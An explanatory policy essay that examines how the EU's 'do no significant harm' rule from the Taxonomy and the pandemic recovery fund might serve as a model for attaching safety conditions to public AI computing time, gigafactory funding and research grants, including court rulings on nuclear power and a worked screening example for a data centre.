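# Attaching safety conditions to public computing power and AI funding, on the model of the EU's "do no significant harm" rule

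## The "do no significant harm" rule and Europe's public money for AI

The European Union and its member states plan to invest up to €10 billion of public money in a few very large AI computing sites. They already give AI developers time on public supercomputers and fund AI research through grants. The question is whether a company or laboratory that takes this support should have to meet safety conditions, meaning binding requirements that aim to prevent serious harm from AI models or their use.

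EU law already has a roughly similar rule for environmental harm. Since 2021, governments that spend money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund have had to show that none of their projects seriously damages the environment, however useful the project may be in other ways. This "do no significant harm" (DNSH) rule is an appealing template for AI because it worked as a condition of funding. It required no new offence or regulator, and a government that disliked it could turn down the money. However, harm from AI may be harder to judge in advance. An engineer can tell before construction starts which river a dam will block, but the harm an AI model can do depends on its capabilities and on who gets hold of it, and nobody knows either for certain when a laboratory applies for computing time.

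### From a green label to a condition for funding

The legal definition of DNSH sits in the EU Taxonomy, Regulation (EU) 2020/852, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2020. The Taxonomy is a classification of economic activities. Legislators wanted to settle which activities an investor may call environmentally sustainable, at a time when fund managers could attach the word "green" to more or less anything. They chose six environmental objectives:

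- climate change mitigation, which mostly means cutting greenhouse gas emissions
- climate change adaptation
- water and marine resources, including their protection and sustainable use
- the transition to a circular economy, with more reuse and recycling and less waste
- pollution prevention and control
- the protection and restoration of biodiversity and ecosystems

An activity counts as sustainable if it contributes substantially to at least one of these objectives, does no significant harm to any of the others, respects minimum standards on labour and human rights, and passes the technical screening criteria, which are detailed tests that the Commission writes for each type of activity. The harm requirement means that a benefit to one objective cannot make up for significant harm to another. For example, a dam that saves a lot of carbon but ruins its river should not earn the label. The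 Taxonomy does not stop the owner from building the dam, but the project loses the label and any investors the label would have attracted.

The EU set up the Recovery and Resilience Facility (RRF) in February 2021 to help member states recover from the pandemic. Its planned size was €724 billion, of which governments signed up for €650 billion (€359 billion in grants and €291 billion in loans), according to *ECA Summarises its Criticism of Recovery and Resilience Facility* in the law journal eucrim. Article 5 of the RRF Regulation allows the facility to finance only measures that respect the "do no significant harm" (DNSH) rule, so the rule covered every measure in every national plan.

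Legislators borrowed only part of the Taxonomy for the RRF. New software for a tax office or a training scheme for nurses could get funding without contributing to any of the Taxonomy's six environmental objectives, provided it did no significant harm to them. Doing no significant harm had been one of several conditions for a green label, and it became a condition for all RRF spending, green or not. An AI version could work the same way. A hospital group that wants computing time to train a model for reading scans would have to avoid serious harms but would not have to do any safety research.

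Many EU programmes reimburse costs, but under the RRF the EU and each government agreed milestones and targets in advance, such as a reform passed by a certain date or a number of homes renovated. The Commission paid an instalment once the government had reached them, whatever the work had cost. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, thinks the scheme tracked progress in implementation more than performance, according to eucrim. The Commission could withhold an instalment from a member state, but it had no contract with the firms doing the work. Anyone who copies the rule has to decide whether to penalise the government or the firms.

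### Three streams of public AI money

Most of the EU's public computing runs through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership of the EU, participating countries and private members that buys supercomputers and shares out time on them. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) set the EU's contribution to EuroHPC at up to €4.12 billion, on condition that the participating countries at least match it. It also gave EuroHPC the new task of supporting AI gigafactories.

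Gigafactories are the newest and largest stream. In law, a gigafactory is a site with enough capacity to handle very large AI models from development through large-scale inference (running the finished model for its users). EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set the minimum at 75,000 H100-equivalents for a moderate site and 100,000 for a large one. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful of EuroHPC's existing AI machines, has around 24,000. Agence Europe reported that moderate sites may open with 25,000 advanced processors, about JUPITER's size, but must reach 75,000 in a second phase.

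EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set out a plan for up to seven sites. The public offer is up to €10 billion, and the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform expects it to draw in another €20 billion from private investors (*EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, 2026). Each of up to four projects in the first lot can receive up to €100 million of EU money in phase one and up to €400 million more in phase two, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The second lot covers up to three larger sites, with a ceiling of €1 billion each, according to *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) from the Spanish legal news site El Derecho. At these ceilings, the EU would contribute €5 billion across the two lots, and member states have to match it,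 which brings the total to €10 billion.

Most of that money is not yet committed. In *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the think tank Open Future counted only about €1 billion of EU funding as firm. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states had not agreed on as of July 2026. The delay helps anyone who wants safety conditions, because legislators still have to settle the rules for the larger part of the money.

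EuroHPC and the participating countries provide this support by buying access time, a guaranteed share of each machine's computing hours. Together they act as an anchor customer, a large buyer that commits early enough for investors to rely on it. The Council of the European Union capped the EU's part at 17% of the capital cost of the site's computing infrastructure, or access time of the same value, and required the countries to put in at least as much. If the countries only match the EU's part, the public pays for about a third of that capital cost and gets hours in proportion. The consortium that builds the site covers everything else, including the running costs, and sells the remaining hours to its own customers. A safety condition on the public hours alone would therefore not apply to most of the machine's use. A condition on the operator could cover all of it, but operators could fairly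 object that paying a third of the capital cost does not obviously entitle the public to set terms for every customer.

This stream has one direct link to the original DNSH rule. The Council allowed countries to pay for their gigafactory share with RRF money if they transferred it to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026. The environmental rule should still apply to any money transferred this way. It covers the site's emissions, water and waste, but not the models trained there.

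No consortium has won a contract yet. EuroHPC first asked for bids by 12 November 2026. It then moved the deadline for the first lot to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the second lot moved to 3 December and then, according to unnamed sources cited by El Derecho, to 30 December. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

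Public bodies also provide support as access time on computers they own, so the user receives hours instead of euros. EuroHPC JU counts 12 supercomputers, including Alice Recoque in France, which will arrive only in 2027. JUPITER ranks among the ten most powerful systems in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). An AI factory is one of these supercomputers with AI equipment and a support service for its users. EuroHPC JU's slides list 19 AI factories in 16 countries, with an investment of €2.6 billion, and 13 smaller "antennas" that link other places to them. Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for hours through EuroHPC's access calls, and the AI factories support start-ups and small firms free of charge.

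The 2026 regulation has just opened up the most sensitive use of public computing time. After an EU-wide competition, EuroHPC may give the EU's access time on AI factories and gigafactories free to European projects that develop open frontier models. The developers must make those models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. If "open" comes to mean that anyone can download a model, the developer will be unable to withdraw it after release. Any safety check would therefore have to come before release, and the funder is one of the few parties that can insist on one.

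Research grants are the hardest stream to measure because the EU has no single budget line for AI. Horizon Europe, its research programme, has more than €90 billion for all fields from 2021 to 2027. Since 2021, the Commission has planned to spend about €1 billion a year on AI from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, the EU's programme for rolling out digital technology. This figure overlaps with the other streams, so adding all three together would count some money twice. Of EuroHPC's €4.12 billion, for example, up to €1.66 billion comes from Horizon Europe and up to €2.14 billion from Digital Europe.

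The access rules adopted by the Council of the European Union allow a company with a Horizon Europe grant for an AI project to get free computing hours on a gigafactory for the same research. Its funders could attach a safety condition to the grant, the hours or both. With both, a company that avoided one condition might still be subject to the other.

### Eligibility conditions, award criteria and contract terms

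A public body can attach a safety requirement to its support at three points, and the choice matters. Suppose a national agency has one million hours of computing time to give away, and two laboratories want it to train a model that designs proteins. Laboratory A has the better science but no plan for testing whether its model could help someone make a toxin. Laboratory B has a careful plan for this.

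If the agency makes a testing plan an eligibility condition, the requirement is pass or fail, and A is rejected before the agency assesses its science. If the agency makes the plan an award criterion, it might give 20 marks out of 100 for the plan and 80 for the science. A scores 76 for science and nothing for its plan, while B scores 55 and 18, so A wins by 76 to 73 and trains its model without a testing plan. A contract term applies after the agency has chosen a winner. The winner gets the first half-million hours straight away, and the second half-million only after handing over test results from the partly trained model. A laboratory that hands over nothing loses the remaining hours and may have to pay for the ones it has used.

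The eligibility condition is the strictest of these, but the agency applies it before the model exists, so it can judge only a document. Applicants quickly learn what a passing document looks like. An award criterion lets a strong applicant make up for poor safety with good science, as A did, but it also rewards laboratories for doing more than the minimum, which a pass mark cannot do. Only the contract term lets the agency examine the actual model, and it is of little use if nobody at the agency can interpret the results.

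Under the RRF, DNSH was purely an eligibility condition. The Commission could grade a national plan only A or C on DNSH, and a C meant the plan was rejected. The gigafactory call has room for all three kinds of condition, because EuroHPC JU applies pass-or-fail exclusion and selection criteria, then scores proposals against award criteria, and attaches a model contract for the winners to sign.

### What makes a condition binding

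Many funding documents mention safety without binding anyone. A condition binds a recipient when it has a defined harm, a check, and a consequence for failing the check. If the protein laboratory's contract only obliges it to "act responsibly", no test result could prove a breach, because the contract doesn't define irresponsible conduct. If the contract does name the harm, for example a model that gives a novice working instructions for a toxin, but nobody runs the test, the agency has only the laboratory's word. And if someone runs the test, the model fails, and the agency releases the second half-million hours anyway, every later applicant will know that the agency doesn't enforce the clause.

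On paper, DNSH worked as a binding condition. The Taxonomy defined the harm, governments assessed their own measures, the Commission reviewed those assessments, and a measure that failed could not be funded. The RRF is therefore useful evidence, because it tested at full scale, across hundreds of billions of euros, whether such a condition holds when governments badly want the money.

A funding condition adds something only if it demands more than the law does or catches a problem sooner than a regulator would. At the launch of the gigafactory call, the Commission said that AI products developed with the growing network of data centres will "follow EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics" (ABC News, *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). EU law already applies to those products whether or not the developer took public money, so by this test the Commission's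 statement is not a funding condition.

The consequence of breaking a condition is also where computing time differs most from cash. A ministry can ask for a grant back, but it cannot recover hours that a laboratory has used or undo the training done with them. In the example, the agency has its main leverage over the laboratory while it still has hours to withhold.

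## How "significant harm" is defined

Article 17 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2020/852 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), the EU Taxonomy, defines significant harm in less than a page and without thresholds. It lists the kinds of harm that count under each environmental objective and leaves the Commission to decide what the operator of a given activity has to prove. Anyone writing a similar rule for AI would have to decide how much to set in the law and how much to leave to technical tests that officials can update.

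### What Article 17 covers

An activity significantly harms climate change mitigation if it "leads to significant greenhouse gas emissions". This definition is close to circular, and it gives no amount, rate per unit of output or comparison that would separate a bakery's emissions from those of a steelworks.

For climate change adaptation, an activity does significant harm if it worsens the impact of the present or expected future climate on people, nature, assets or the activity itself. A company that builds a server hall on a flood plain can therefore fail the test by endangering its own servers. The test requires a forecast, but legislators did not specify which climate scenario to use or how many years ahead to look.

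The water test is one of the firmer ones, though its wording seems vague. An activity fails if it is detrimental to the "good status" or "good ecological potential" of a body of water, or to the good environmental status of the sea. These terms come from older EU water and marine laws, under which national authorities already classify rivers, lakes and coasts. The test does not include the word "significant", so on a literal reading any detriment to a river's good status is enough to fail it.

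The circular economy has the longest definition. Significant inefficiency in the use of materials, energy, water or land counts as harm, and so does a significant increase in waste, except for the burning of non-recyclable hazardous waste. The third case is long-term waste disposal that "may cause significant and long-term harm to the environment". This is the only place in Article 17 where possible harm is enough. Elsewhere, the activity has to lead to the harm or be detrimental.

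An activity fails the pollution objective if it significantly increases the pollutants released into air, water or land "compared with the situation before the activity started". No other objective has an explicit baseline of this kind. An activity fails the biodiversity objective if it significantly damages the health of ecosystems or their ability to recover, or if it worsens the conservation status of a habitat or species.

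Article 17(2) requires the assessor to consider an activity's products and services as well as the activity itself, including how they are made, used and disposed of. A car factory that pollutes little could therefore still do significant harm through the cars it makes. For AI, the same reading would cover how people use the finished model.

A government official could not decide a real application with this text alone, but legislators had a reason to leave it open. According to the case-law digest of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court, the EU's lower court, observed in a 2025 judgment that a law listing every technology would soon be out of date. That reason is stronger for AI, where a test written around one generation of models can be obsolete in a year. The drawback is that the Commission then has to make some politically charged decisions.

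### Four kinds of test

The same regulation sets rules for how the Commission turns Article 17 into technical screening criteria. The criteria must draw on conclusive scientific evidence and the precautionary principle, and be easy to use and verify. They should contain numbers where possible.

The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2026) describes how officials set the harm tests for the climate objective. They first asked whether an activity could emit a lot of greenhouse gas. If not, they wrote no test. If so, they looked for a minimum requirement in existing EU law, and where there was none they took figures from other legal instruments, including data from plants in the EU's emissions trading system. The tests for climate and the other objectives fall into four types. An outsider, such as an auditor or a campaign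 group, can check some of them much more easily than others.

Some tests for significant harm are numerical. For electricity, the 2021 criteria set the threshold for significant harm to the climate at 270 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour of direct emissions. The usual threshold for a substantial contribution to climate mitigation is 100 grams. An outsider with a plant's fuel and output records can repeat the calculation and get the same answer, so numerical tests are the easiest kind to audit.

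But someone has to choose the limit, and the Commission has shown that it will change a limit that an industry cannot meet. No gas plant without carbon capture can get below 100 grams, so in 2022 the Commission let some gas plants qualify as green at higher emissions if they replaced plants burning solid or liquid fossil fuels and cut emissions by at least 55% over their lifetimes. The General Court accepted this in 2025.

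**Compliance with existing law.** A hydropower operator shows that a dam does no significant harm to its river mainly by meeting requirements that come from EU water law. In its 2026 draft, the European Commission proposed aligning the test more closely with that law, arguing that the law already provides robust safeguards. An outsider can check whether the operator has a permit, but how reliable the permit is depends on the authority that issued it. This kind of test mostly adds a second opportunity to enforce existing law.

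For climate change adaptation, every activity has to follow the same kind of procedure. The operator assesses which climate risks the activity faces and, where necessary, plans and puts in place protective measures. Some energy operators similarly need a plan for monitoring methane leaks. An auditor can confirm that the assessment exists and that the operator built any protection it called for, such as a flood wall. But judging the quality of the assessment takes a specialist, and an operator who underestimates the risk may well pass.

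The Commission's 2026 draft would drop the climate-risk assessment for trucks, ships and other mobile assets, because they travel too widely for anyone to assess their exposure. AI models may pose a similar problem. A developer can study the risks of one known use, but a model that anyone can download has no fixed location or user.

**Outright exclusion.** Legislators barred power generation from solid fossil fuels, such as coal, from the green label, whatever the plant's efficiency. An inspector can easily check this by looking at the plant. An exclusion is harder to apply when it depends on what customers do. Under the existing transport criteria, an operator's vehicles must not be dedicated to carrying fossil fuels, yet the operator often has no control over the cargo. The Commission therefore proposed to exclude only vehicles and facilities designed specifically for pure fossil fuels.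 Inspectors can check a tanker's design more easily than they can predict its cargo. The operator of a public supercomputer is in much the same position as the transport operator. It can control which machines it offers and to whom, but it cannot as easily know what each customer trains.

Sometimes the Commission wrote no test. The criteria for wind power, for example, contain only "N/A" for harm to the objective of preventing pollution. Groups opposed to wind farms challenged this, and the General Court conceded in September 2025 that the entry "may come as a surprise". It still rejected their case because they had not proved that the Commission made a manifest error. It also held that harm tests do not need precise thresholds.

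A case brought by the environmental law organisation ClientEarth is more troubling for anyone who wants to regulate a young technology this way. ClientEarth wanted a harm test for burning forest wood that reflected the principle of cascading use, under which wood should go to its most valuable uses before it is burned. The Commission replied that it lacked the scientific evidence to write such a test, and pointed to obligations in renewable energy law. In the meantime, burning forest wood could qualify as green. ClientEarth argued that an activity should stay off the list until the evidence was conclusive, but the General Court sided with the Commission. In its 2026 draft, about five years after the first criteria, the Commission proposed to apply the cascading principle.

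If AI funders followed this approach, they would waive a test whenever the science of measuring a danger was immature, as it is for many of the most serious dangers from AI.

### What a data centre has to show

Data centres have their own entry in the Taxonomy, activity 8.1, "data processing, hosting and related activities". An operator who wants the green label for climate mitigation has to adopt the relevant "expected practices" in the European Code of Conduct on Data Centre Energy Efficiency, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Sustainability and the EU Taxonomy*. An independent third party has to verify this at least every three years.

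The code is a voluntary list of good engineering practices, such as keeping hot and cold air apart or switching off unused servers. Companies that sign up usually report on themselves once a year, according to *Critical role for Europe's data center code of conduct* (2024) by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory organisation. The Uptime Institute (2025) counts 106 of the code's 163 practices in the Taxonomy test.

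A recommendation to "consider" something is no use to an auditor, since an operator can consider it and do nothing. The *Assessment Framework for Data Centres in the Context of Activity 8.1* (2023), from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, solved this by rewriting the recommendations in the voluntary code of conduct for data centres as requirements. Mark Acton, a consultant quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *EU turns the Code of Conduct for data centers*, called the framework "merely a re-worded version" of the code. He was probably right, but the rewording let an outsider judge whether an operator had complied. It could not make the practices more demanding than they were in the code. A funder could rewrite a voluntary code on AI safety in the same way, but the resulting requirements would be no more demanding than that code.

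The code covers the contribution to climate mitigation. The operator must also avoid significant harm to the other five objectives, for which the 2021 criteria use a mix of tests. The operator needs a climate-risk assessment, a plan for protecting water and a waste plan for old equipment, and its servers must meet EU ecodesign and hazardous-substance rules. The entry for pollution and biodiversity is "N/A", as it is for pollution from wind farms. The criteria also set a numerical limit on the warming effect of refrigerants, but as part of the contribution test.

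Two revisions are under way. According to the Uptime Institute, the Platform on Sustainable Finance, an expert group that advises the Commission, recommended replacing the list of practices with a "maturity model" that grades operators by how advanced their practice is. In its March 2026 draft, the Commission gave a narrower reason for changing the criteria for information and communication activities, namely a new EU law on fluorinated gases, which many cooling systems contain. The Commission adopted amended criteria for the Taxonomy on 26 November (European Commission, *Commission adopts amended criteria to simplify the EU taxonomy*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council must now scrutinise them, so operators still work with the existing test (The Brussels Times, *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny*, 2026).

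The Commission is also building a purely numerical test for data centres. In September 2026 it published the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). Its March draft, the *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), sorted sites by power usage effectiveness, a site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Class A meant 1.15 or less, class B up to 1.25 and class C up to 1.35. The first labels are due in August 2027, and the Commission intends the ratings to feed into the Taxonomy, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. Linklaters also notes that a later review will consider certifying or auditing part of the reported data, which suggests the early labels will depend heavily on figures that operators supply. Unaudited ratings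 could easily be less reliable than an audited checklist.

The ratio also measures only efficiency, not total electricity use, although Article 17 is about significant emissions. A site that draws 115 megawatts to run 100 megawatts of computers would have a ratio of 1.15, which puts it in class A. A site ten times as large with the same ratio would get the same grade. The Commission is separately consulting until 14 December 2026 on minimum performance standards for data centres, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

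### Nuclear power and the rare catastrophe

Most of the harms in Article 17 occur during normal operation. A coal plant, for example, emits carbon dioxide whenever it runs, and an inspector can measure it. A nuclear plant normally emits very little but could, in a rare accident, contaminate a whole region. Nuclear power is the closest case in the Taxonomy to advanced AI, where the fear is that a few models could do enormous damage even though the typical model does no great harm.

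A harm test is hard to apply to unlikely but severe accidents. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe accident in any year. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the chance is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or 4% over 40 years. Any single reactor will almost certainly never harm anyone this way, so it is unclear whether it can be said to "lead to" a significant increase in pollution. The article doesn't provide for multiplying a harm by its probability, or for a worst case that is unacceptable at any probability.

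The Commission's first group of expert advisers on the Taxonomy did not settle whether nuclear energy does significant harm, and recommended further studies. The Commission then asked its Joint Research Centre (JRC), which reported in 2021 that it had found no science-based evidence that nuclear energy does more harm to human health or the environment than other electricity sources already in the Taxonomy. The JRC accepted that nobody can completely rule out a severe accident, but it compared sources by expected deaths per unit of electricity and found that the newest reactor designs had the lowest rate. For high-level waste, it relied on a broad scientific consensus that deep underground disposal is safe.

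The Commission sent the report to two groups of experts for review. One of them, the Scientific Committee on Health, Environmental and Emerging Risks, objected that in many places the JRC had shown only that nuclear power does less harm than at least one other technology. That is different from showing that it does no significant harm. A plant that kills fewer birds than a wind farm, for example, could still kill too many.

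Expected deaths are also a poor guide to the worst case. Two technologies can cause the same average number of deaths, one through frequent small accidents and the other through a single disaster every few centuries. A government might reasonably treat the second as worse because a disaster can force people to evacuate land and strain the state, but the average doesn't reflect this difference. AI developers often make the same sort of comparison when they argue that a new model adds little risk because similar models are already available. Each release can pass that test while the total risk keeps growing.

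In March 2022 the Commission added nuclear power and fossil gas to the Taxonomy, with conditions. One condition for a new nuclear plant was that the country had a documented plan to have a disposal site for high-level waste operating by 2050. France welcomed the proposal and Germany rejected it. Opponents did not win the majority needed to block it in either the Council or the Parliament, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Urteil des Gerichts der EU vom 10. September 2025* (2025), a briefing by the German parliament's research staff. Austria sued in October 2022 (case T-625/22) with Luxembourg's support. Nine countries, including France, Poland and Finland, backed the Commission.

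### What the General Court accepted as enough

The General Court dismissed Austria's case on 10 September 2025. The court said the Commission has broad discretion over complex scientific assessments, so the judges would not replace the Commission's judgment with their own. They would only check whether the evidence was accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the Commission's conclusion. To win, Austria needed evidence strong enough to make the Commission's findings implausible.

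Austria argued that precaution required the Commission to ask whether it could exclude every reasonable doubt, and that a lack of scientific evidence of harm was irrelevant. The court disagreed because such a test would amount to demanding zero risk, which EU case law does not do. In its view, precaution involves a scientific assessment of the risks, a decision on how much risk is acceptable and, if needed, protective measures. The court accepted a standard under which an activity passes if there is no scientific evidence of significant harm.

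On reactor accidents, the judges held that the DNSH test applies only through the technical screening criteria, not in the abstract. The Commission had written the EU's nuclear safety rules into those criteria, along with the latest guidelines from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the association of Western European nuclear regulators. The EU rules are meant to make serious accidents less likely and less severe. The judges found that Austria had not shown that the Commission made a manifest error in concluding that a plant following them does no significant harm.

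The court ruled that the European Commission had no duty to demand more protection than existing rules provide (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas*, 2025). It found Austria's arguments about droughts and other climate hazards "too speculative". It also ruled that the Commission did not need scientific proof beyond doubt that the final disposal of nuclear waste will be harmless.

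So the Commission never had to specify an acceptable probability of disaster. It was enough that an expert assessment found no evidence of significant harm, that a body of safety law addressed the accident in question, and that the challenger could not make the assessment look implausible. This approach is at least defensible for nuclear power, because reactors have run for decades, their accidents are well documented, and each country has a regulator that can shut a plant down.

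A new AI model would meet the same standard far too easily. With no accident record and few agreed measurements, "no evidence of significant harm" may only mean that nobody has looked properly. Compliance with existing AI law could also replace a safety test only if that law were as specific about catastrophic accidents as nuclear law is. A drafter who wants a stricter standard has to write it into the text, for example by requiring applicants to show that they ran particular tests and what the tests found. The judgment probably allows this. It established that the Commission was allowed to include nuclear power, and judges who defer to a lenient assessment should in principle also defer to a strict one that is well reasoned.

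The court also read the life-cycle requirement narrowly. The Commission did not have to count uranium mining, enrichment or transport, because they are separate activities upstream or downstream of the power plant. It could also leave out armed conflict, sabotage and the spread of nuclear weapons. This gives AI developers less support than it seems to for arguing that misuse by strangers is outside the assessment too, because Article 17 expressly covers the use of an activity's products. Planning a cyberattack with an AI model is a use of the model, while making a bomb is not a use of the electricity that a reactor sells. An AI rule should still name misuse explicitly so that its coverage does not depend on a judge's interpretation.

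The judgment makes it very hard for a government to prove its case when it disagrees with the Commission about a rare disaster. Dörte Fouquet, director of the renewable energy federation EREF, called it "a blank cheque for gas and nuclear" in an EREF statement (2025). That slightly overstates the point, since the court did examine the evidence and the Commission did attach conditions.

Austria's government decided to appeal after a legal review, according to Vienna.at's *Gas and Nuclear Power Classified as Sustainable*. Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling* (2025) reported the appeal on 20 November 2025. An appeal to the Court of Justice can deal only with points of law, so the court will not reassess the accident evidence, but it could still rule that the General Court misunderstood what the precautionary principle requires.

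## How a project is screened for harm

Article 17 defines significant harm, but officials with many projects to approve need a practical way to apply the definition. For the RRF, the Commission turned the article into a short form that governments had to complete for every measure in their recovery plans. Suppose a digital ministry wants €60 million of RRF money for a data centre that will host tax and health records. The ministry describes the project and fills in the form. The Commission reviews the form with the rest of the plan, and the Council approves the plan as a whole. The contractor who then builds the site probably never sees the form.

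### The two parts of the form

The form comes from the European Commission's *Technical guidance on the application of ‘do no significant harm’* (2021). Governments had to assess each reform and investment separately, so a mostly green plan could not make up for one harmful measure. They could assess a reform of social protection for the self-employed in a line or two, but a reform that led state-owned banks to lend more for fossil fuels could fail. The European Union (2024) later extended the rule to the REPowerEU chapters, which governments added to their plans in order to cut the use of Russian fossil fuels, but allowed exceptions.

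Part 1 of the form lists the six environmental objectives, and the ministry ticks "yes" or "no" beside each one. "Yes" means that the objective needs a full assessment. "No" means that a brief reason will do, and the Commission accepted only three reasons:

- The measure has no foreseeable impact on the objective, or an insignificant one.
- The measure counts as 100% support for the objective in the RRF's system for tracking green spending. A score of 40% is not enough.
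- The measure contributes substantially to the objective under the Taxonomy.

Part 2 has a set question for each objective that needs a full assessment. The questions follow Article 17 closely. For example, for climate change mitigation, the ministry has to say whether it expects the measure to lead to significant greenhouse gas emissions. The question is followed by a column headed "No" and a column for the justification. There is no "Yes" column because a measure with that answer could not be in the plan.

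So in Part 2 the ministry only argues for an answer that the Commission has already printed. The ministry's real choice is in Part 1, where ticking "no" spares it the full assessment. A "no" can also be very easy to justify. The Commission published six worked examples with the form, and in five of them it dismissed objectives with nearly the same sentence, that the activity "has an insignificant foreseeable impact on this environmental objective", sometimes adding nothing else. Any ministry could copy the sentence, and some governments used such shortcuts heavily.

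For Part 2, the European Commission offered an optional list of evidence, including environmental permits, impact assessments, certified environmental management systems and compliance with an industry's best available techniques. For an investment above €10 million, a government could point to a climate risk assessment that "has been carried out or is planned", so even a planned assessment could support the claim that the risk was acceptable.

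Compliance with EU environmental law was strong evidence that a project did no significant harm, but it was not enough on its own. A coal-fired power station, for example, can complete its required environmental impact assessment and still emit a lot of carbon dioxide. The RRF was stricter on this point than the reasoning the General Court later accepted for nuclear power, which relied mainly on compliance with safety law.

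A single bad answer was enough for a measure to fail. In one of the Commission's examples, a government wants to build waste incinerators that burn only biomass, have protection against landslides and stand well away from nature reserves. The measure still fails because new incinerators significantly increase the burning of waste that could have been recycled.

### Harm compared with what

The ministry had to count direct effects and reasonably foreseeable indirect ones. For a new road, these include the materials used to build it and the emissions from the extra traffic. As under Article 17, the assessment covered the whole life cycle, but the ministry did not need a formal life-cycle analysis.

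The choice of baseline could decide the result. If a feasible alternative with low environmental impact existed, the European Commission compared the measure with doing nothing. For example, a government scheme that pays drivers to replace cars emitting 180 grams of CO2 per kilometre with new petrol cars emitting 120 would cut emissions per kilometre by a third. The Commission would nevertheless judge the scheme on the 120 grams, because drivers could buy electric cars instead. It used a scheme of this kind as its other example of a measure that fails the test.

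If no such alternative existed, a measure could pass by matching the best environmental performance available in its sector, as long as it did not lock in a harmful technology. In another of the Commission's examples, a renovation programme installs gas boilers and passes because ordinary heat pumps do not fit the buildings. The ministry is the first to judge whether an alternative is feasible, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

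Under this baseline, an AI developer could not argue that a new model adds little risk because similar ones are already available, unless the developer could show that there was no safer way to do the same job.

The Commission was more lenient about accompanying measures. In its example, a new motorway passes the climate test partly because the same national plan includes road tolls, higher fuel taxes and support for rail. This comes close to letting a government offset harm, which the rule is supposed to prevent, and the motorway would remain even if the government later abandoned the fuel taxes.

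### Filling in the form for a data centre

Suppose the ministry's data centre has 10 megawatts of computers and stands on former industrial land beside a river. It cools the computers by evaporating river water and keeps diesel generators for power cuts. The completed form might look like this:

| Objective | Full assessment? | What the ministry writes | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change mitigation | Yes | Emissions will not be significant. The site will follow the EU code of conduct for data centres, and the national grid is adding renewable power. | The ministry decides what "significant" means, and a Commission reviewer can disagree. |
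| Climate change adaptation | Yes | A study found a flood risk, so the server floor will sit above the expected flood level. | A consultant chooses the climate scenario and so the flood level. |
| Water and marine resources | No | The impact is insignificant, and the site has a permit to take river water. | The ministry decides that the impact is insignificant. The water authority decided only on the permit. |
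| Circular economy | Yes | Builders will prepare at least 70% of construction waste for reuse or recycling. The operator will resell or recycle old servers. | The ministry decides whether these steps are adequate. |
| Pollution | Yes | The generators will run only during tests and power cuts. | The ministry decides which pollutants to mention. |
| Biodiversity | No | The site is former industrial land and is not near a protected area. | The ministry decides what counts as near. |

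Climate is the hardest item to judge. If the site uses 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches its computers, it needs 13 megawatts around the clock, or about 114 gigawatt-hours a year. On a fairly clean grid, at 200 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, that causes about 23,000 tonnes of emissions a year. On a coal-heavy grid, at 600 grams, it causes about 68,000 tonnes. The guidance has no threshold for data centres, so it can't be used to determine whether either figure is significant.

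The ministry has at least two ways to avoid arguing about tonnes of emissions. It could cite the Commission's presumption that measures to electrify industry, transport and buildings were compatible with the climate objective, as long as the country was adding renewable power. It would probably do so even though the presumption does not obviously cover a data centre, which mostly creates new demand for electricity instead of replacing something that burned fuel. The ministry could also show that the site passes the Taxonomy's test for data centres, which relies on the code of conduct. It could then tick "no" in Part 1 and write nothing about emissions.

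The answer on water is more worrying. If cooling evaporates one litre for each kilowatt-hour that the computers use, the site loses about 88 million litres a year, roughly what 2,000 people use at home. That loss is trivial for a large river but could matter a great deal for a small one in a dry summer. Because the ministry ticked "no", the Commission might never see the calculation.

An expert might also object to the pollution entry. The guidance counts heat and noise as pollutants, and a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a ministry that mentions only diesel fumes has left out most of what the site releases. A reviewer has to notice the omission and may have little evidence to work from, since the European Commission invited governments to send supporting documents only "in a targeted and limited manner".

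The form has no question about what the computers will do. A ministry would give the same six answers whether the site stored tax records or trained a model that could help design a pathogen.

### From the Commission's grade to the contractor

The Commission could grade a plan A, B or C on most criteria, but only A or C on DNSH. If one measure did significant harm, the whole plan got a C.

The Commission could ask for more information about a doubtful measure, and the government could still redesign the measure or drop it. The Commission eventually endorsed all 27 national plans, so none received a C, the failing grade. The C seems to have worked mainly as a threat during negotiations, and it is hard to tell from the final grades how many harmful projects it removed.

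After a positive assessment, the Council of the European Union adopted a decision on the plan, such as its *approval of the assessment of the recovery and resilience plan for Portugal* (2021). An annex to each decision describes the measures and sets their milestones and targets. At this stage, a promise made on the form could become binding. In an example from the European Commission, a road's impact assessment calls for protective work, and the government could make that work a milestone. The government could also write a minimum share of recycled construction waste into the tender. Environmental milestones followed the same payment rules as all the others.

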